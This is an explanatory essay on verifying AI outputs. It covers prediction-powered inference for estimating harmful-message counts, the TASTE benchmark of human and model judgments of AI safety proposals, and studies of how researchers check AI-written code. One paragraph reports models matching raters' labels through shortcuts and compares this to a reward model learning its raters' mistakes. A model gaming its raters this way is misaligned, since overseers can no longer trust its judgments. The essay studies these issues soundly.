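The platform may care less about individual messages than about how many harmful ones there are. Suppose the model marked 250 of the 10,000 messages as harmful, or 2.5%. Simply reporting that figure would carry over the model's mistakes. Using only the moderators' 400 labels would ignore what the model found in the other 9,600. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two:

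estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)).

The first sum runs over all N messages, and f(xᵢ) is 1 if the model marks message i as harmful and 0 if not. The second sum runs over the n messages that people also labelled, and yⱼ is the person's label. In the sample, the model missed nine harmful messages and wrongly marked three harmless ones as harmful, so the correction is (9 − 3)/400, or 1.5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 4%, or about 400 harmful messages.

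If moderators choose the sample at random, the correction removes the model's bias on average, and the model's quality affects only the precision of the estimate. Here the 95% interval is about 1.7 points either side of the estimate, compared with 1.9 for the moderators' labels alone. This gain is hardly worth the effort, because the model makes almost as many mistakes as there are harmful messages. If 40% of the messages were harmful and the model still made 12 mistakes in 400, adding its labels would shrink the margin from 4.8 points to 1.7.

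With few reference labels, the correction can be too noisy to use. *DelegationBench* compared two ways of ranking models and found that they gave nearly opposite rankings, with a correlation of −0.76. Correcting the rates with one reviewer's labels changed the correlation to −0.21, and using the other's changed it to −0.39. People had reviewed only 14 to 18 of each model's actions, and the researchers concluded that the corrected rates were too imprecise to rank the models.

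The correction also moves the count towards the moderators' opinion, so it can't help when that opinion is wrong. The correction and the error rate both treat people's labels as the truth.

### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

Human labels are especially hard to treat as the truth when the question is whether an idea is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

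Before discussion, two researchers who scored the same proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards between researchers from different discussion pairs. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that one of these confident researchers scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the reference label 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

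The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the label 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. The evidence is weaker still because some proposals appear in up to ten pairs. Every other model Baig and colleagues tested, including the later Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, scored within the range expected from guessing.

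The meaning of 77% agreement depends on whether each pair has a right answer. If it does, and each researcher independently finds it with probability q, two researchers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 77% then implies that q is about 87%. A model that always picked the better proposal would score only about 87%, because about 13% of the reference labels would be wrong. The same calculation for the original 53% gives a q of about 62%.

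The recorded discussions suggest that many disagreements had no right answer available. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of earlier work, which are mistakes that someone can correct. In 23% the researchers expected different experimental results, which nobody could settle without running the experiments. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and no experiment would settle that. (A language model helped to sort the discussions into these groups, so the percentages are themselves labels of the kind at issue.)

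The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes for 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time might raise agreement, at least where people had misread something.

A model can also learn to match the labels without learning to judge proposals. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. This raised some models' scores, but a reward model that learns its raters' mistakes has the same problem.

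Two other benchmarks don't use raters' labels as their main reference. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares a model's proposals with papers by researchers in the same field. This method would give a low score to a brilliant idea that no human had, so *IdeaTaste* also ran a blind review, in which experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals that no human paper resembled. *TasteVal* (2026) compares models with human experts at choosing experiments and scores the choices by the measured results. Choosing experiments is a different task from judging proposals, but anyone who disputes a result can rerun the experiments instead of seeking another opinion, as with a TASTE label.

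### Second models, explanations and confidence scores

Because reading messages is slow, the platform may want a second model to do more of the checking by labeling the same 10,000 messages. If the second model is also wrong 3% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the first model's, both are wrong on only about nine messages. If it repeats half of the first model's mistakes, both are wrong on 150. The platform would see the two models agree in either case. Models do share many mistakes, as when the same wrong mathematics answers fooled most of eight judges. Disagreement between models is still an easy way to find messages that a person should read.

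An automated check can also test a model's consistency without a set of correct answers. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability that models gave to a preference changed by up to 25 percentage points. If the swap reverses the preference, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but a model can also give the same wrong answer in both orders.

Reading many of a model's explanations can similarly reveal a habit that causes mistakes. Models on TASTE were supposed to ignore how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but their explanations relied on this for 42% of the pairs that shared a question. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy on 18 such pairs rose by 17 points. But a single persuasive explanation is weak evidence that a label is right. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty,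 2026) cites an experiment in which explanations could make people rely more on an AI's advice whether or not the advice was correct.

A confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. If the model gives 1,000 labels a score of 97%, about 970 of them should be correct, and checking this requires the same reference labels as before. Even an accurate score describes the labels as a group and doesn't show which ones, about 30 here, are wrong. O'Brien and colleagues note that language models signal their uncertainty poorly. In one study they cite, highlighting words that a model had given a low probability did not change programmers' behavior.

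### How people check what a model gives them

Human review is the remaining substitute, and it depends on what reviewers do. O'Brien and colleagues analysed 527 written accounts in which researchers, most of them at American universities, described a programming task they had used AI for. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher ran the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person.

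The researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to which checks they reported, but was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool and in their own ability to do the task. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves, and experienced ones did the opposite. The study can't show how often people accepted incorrect code, because the accounts come from memory and O'Brien and colleagues did not examine the code. But it suggests that a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence of a careful review. These researchers could also run the code they were checking, which someone reading a label can't do.

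Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the verifiability of an AI agent's output as the expected agreement between a person's judgment of it and the correct judgment. Like Philipp, they warn that tests written by the same AI as the code are not independent evidence, so the user has to check the tests too. For code with a clear specification, a researcher could measure verifiability by comparing people's judgments with a verifier's. For labels of harmful messages, the researcher has no correct judgment to compare with and would have to use other people's opinions instead.

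Other experiments that O'Brien and colleagues cite found that people rely more on an AI when its output takes more effort to check, and that they are less likely to rely on it too much if they have to work on the task before seeing its answer. Labeling the 400 sampled messages before seeing the model's labels takes moderators little extra effort. It also matters a great deal, because moderators who saw those labels first might accept some of the model's mistakes and report fewer than 12 errors. Doing the same for all 10,000 messages would mean that people did the whole job themselves.
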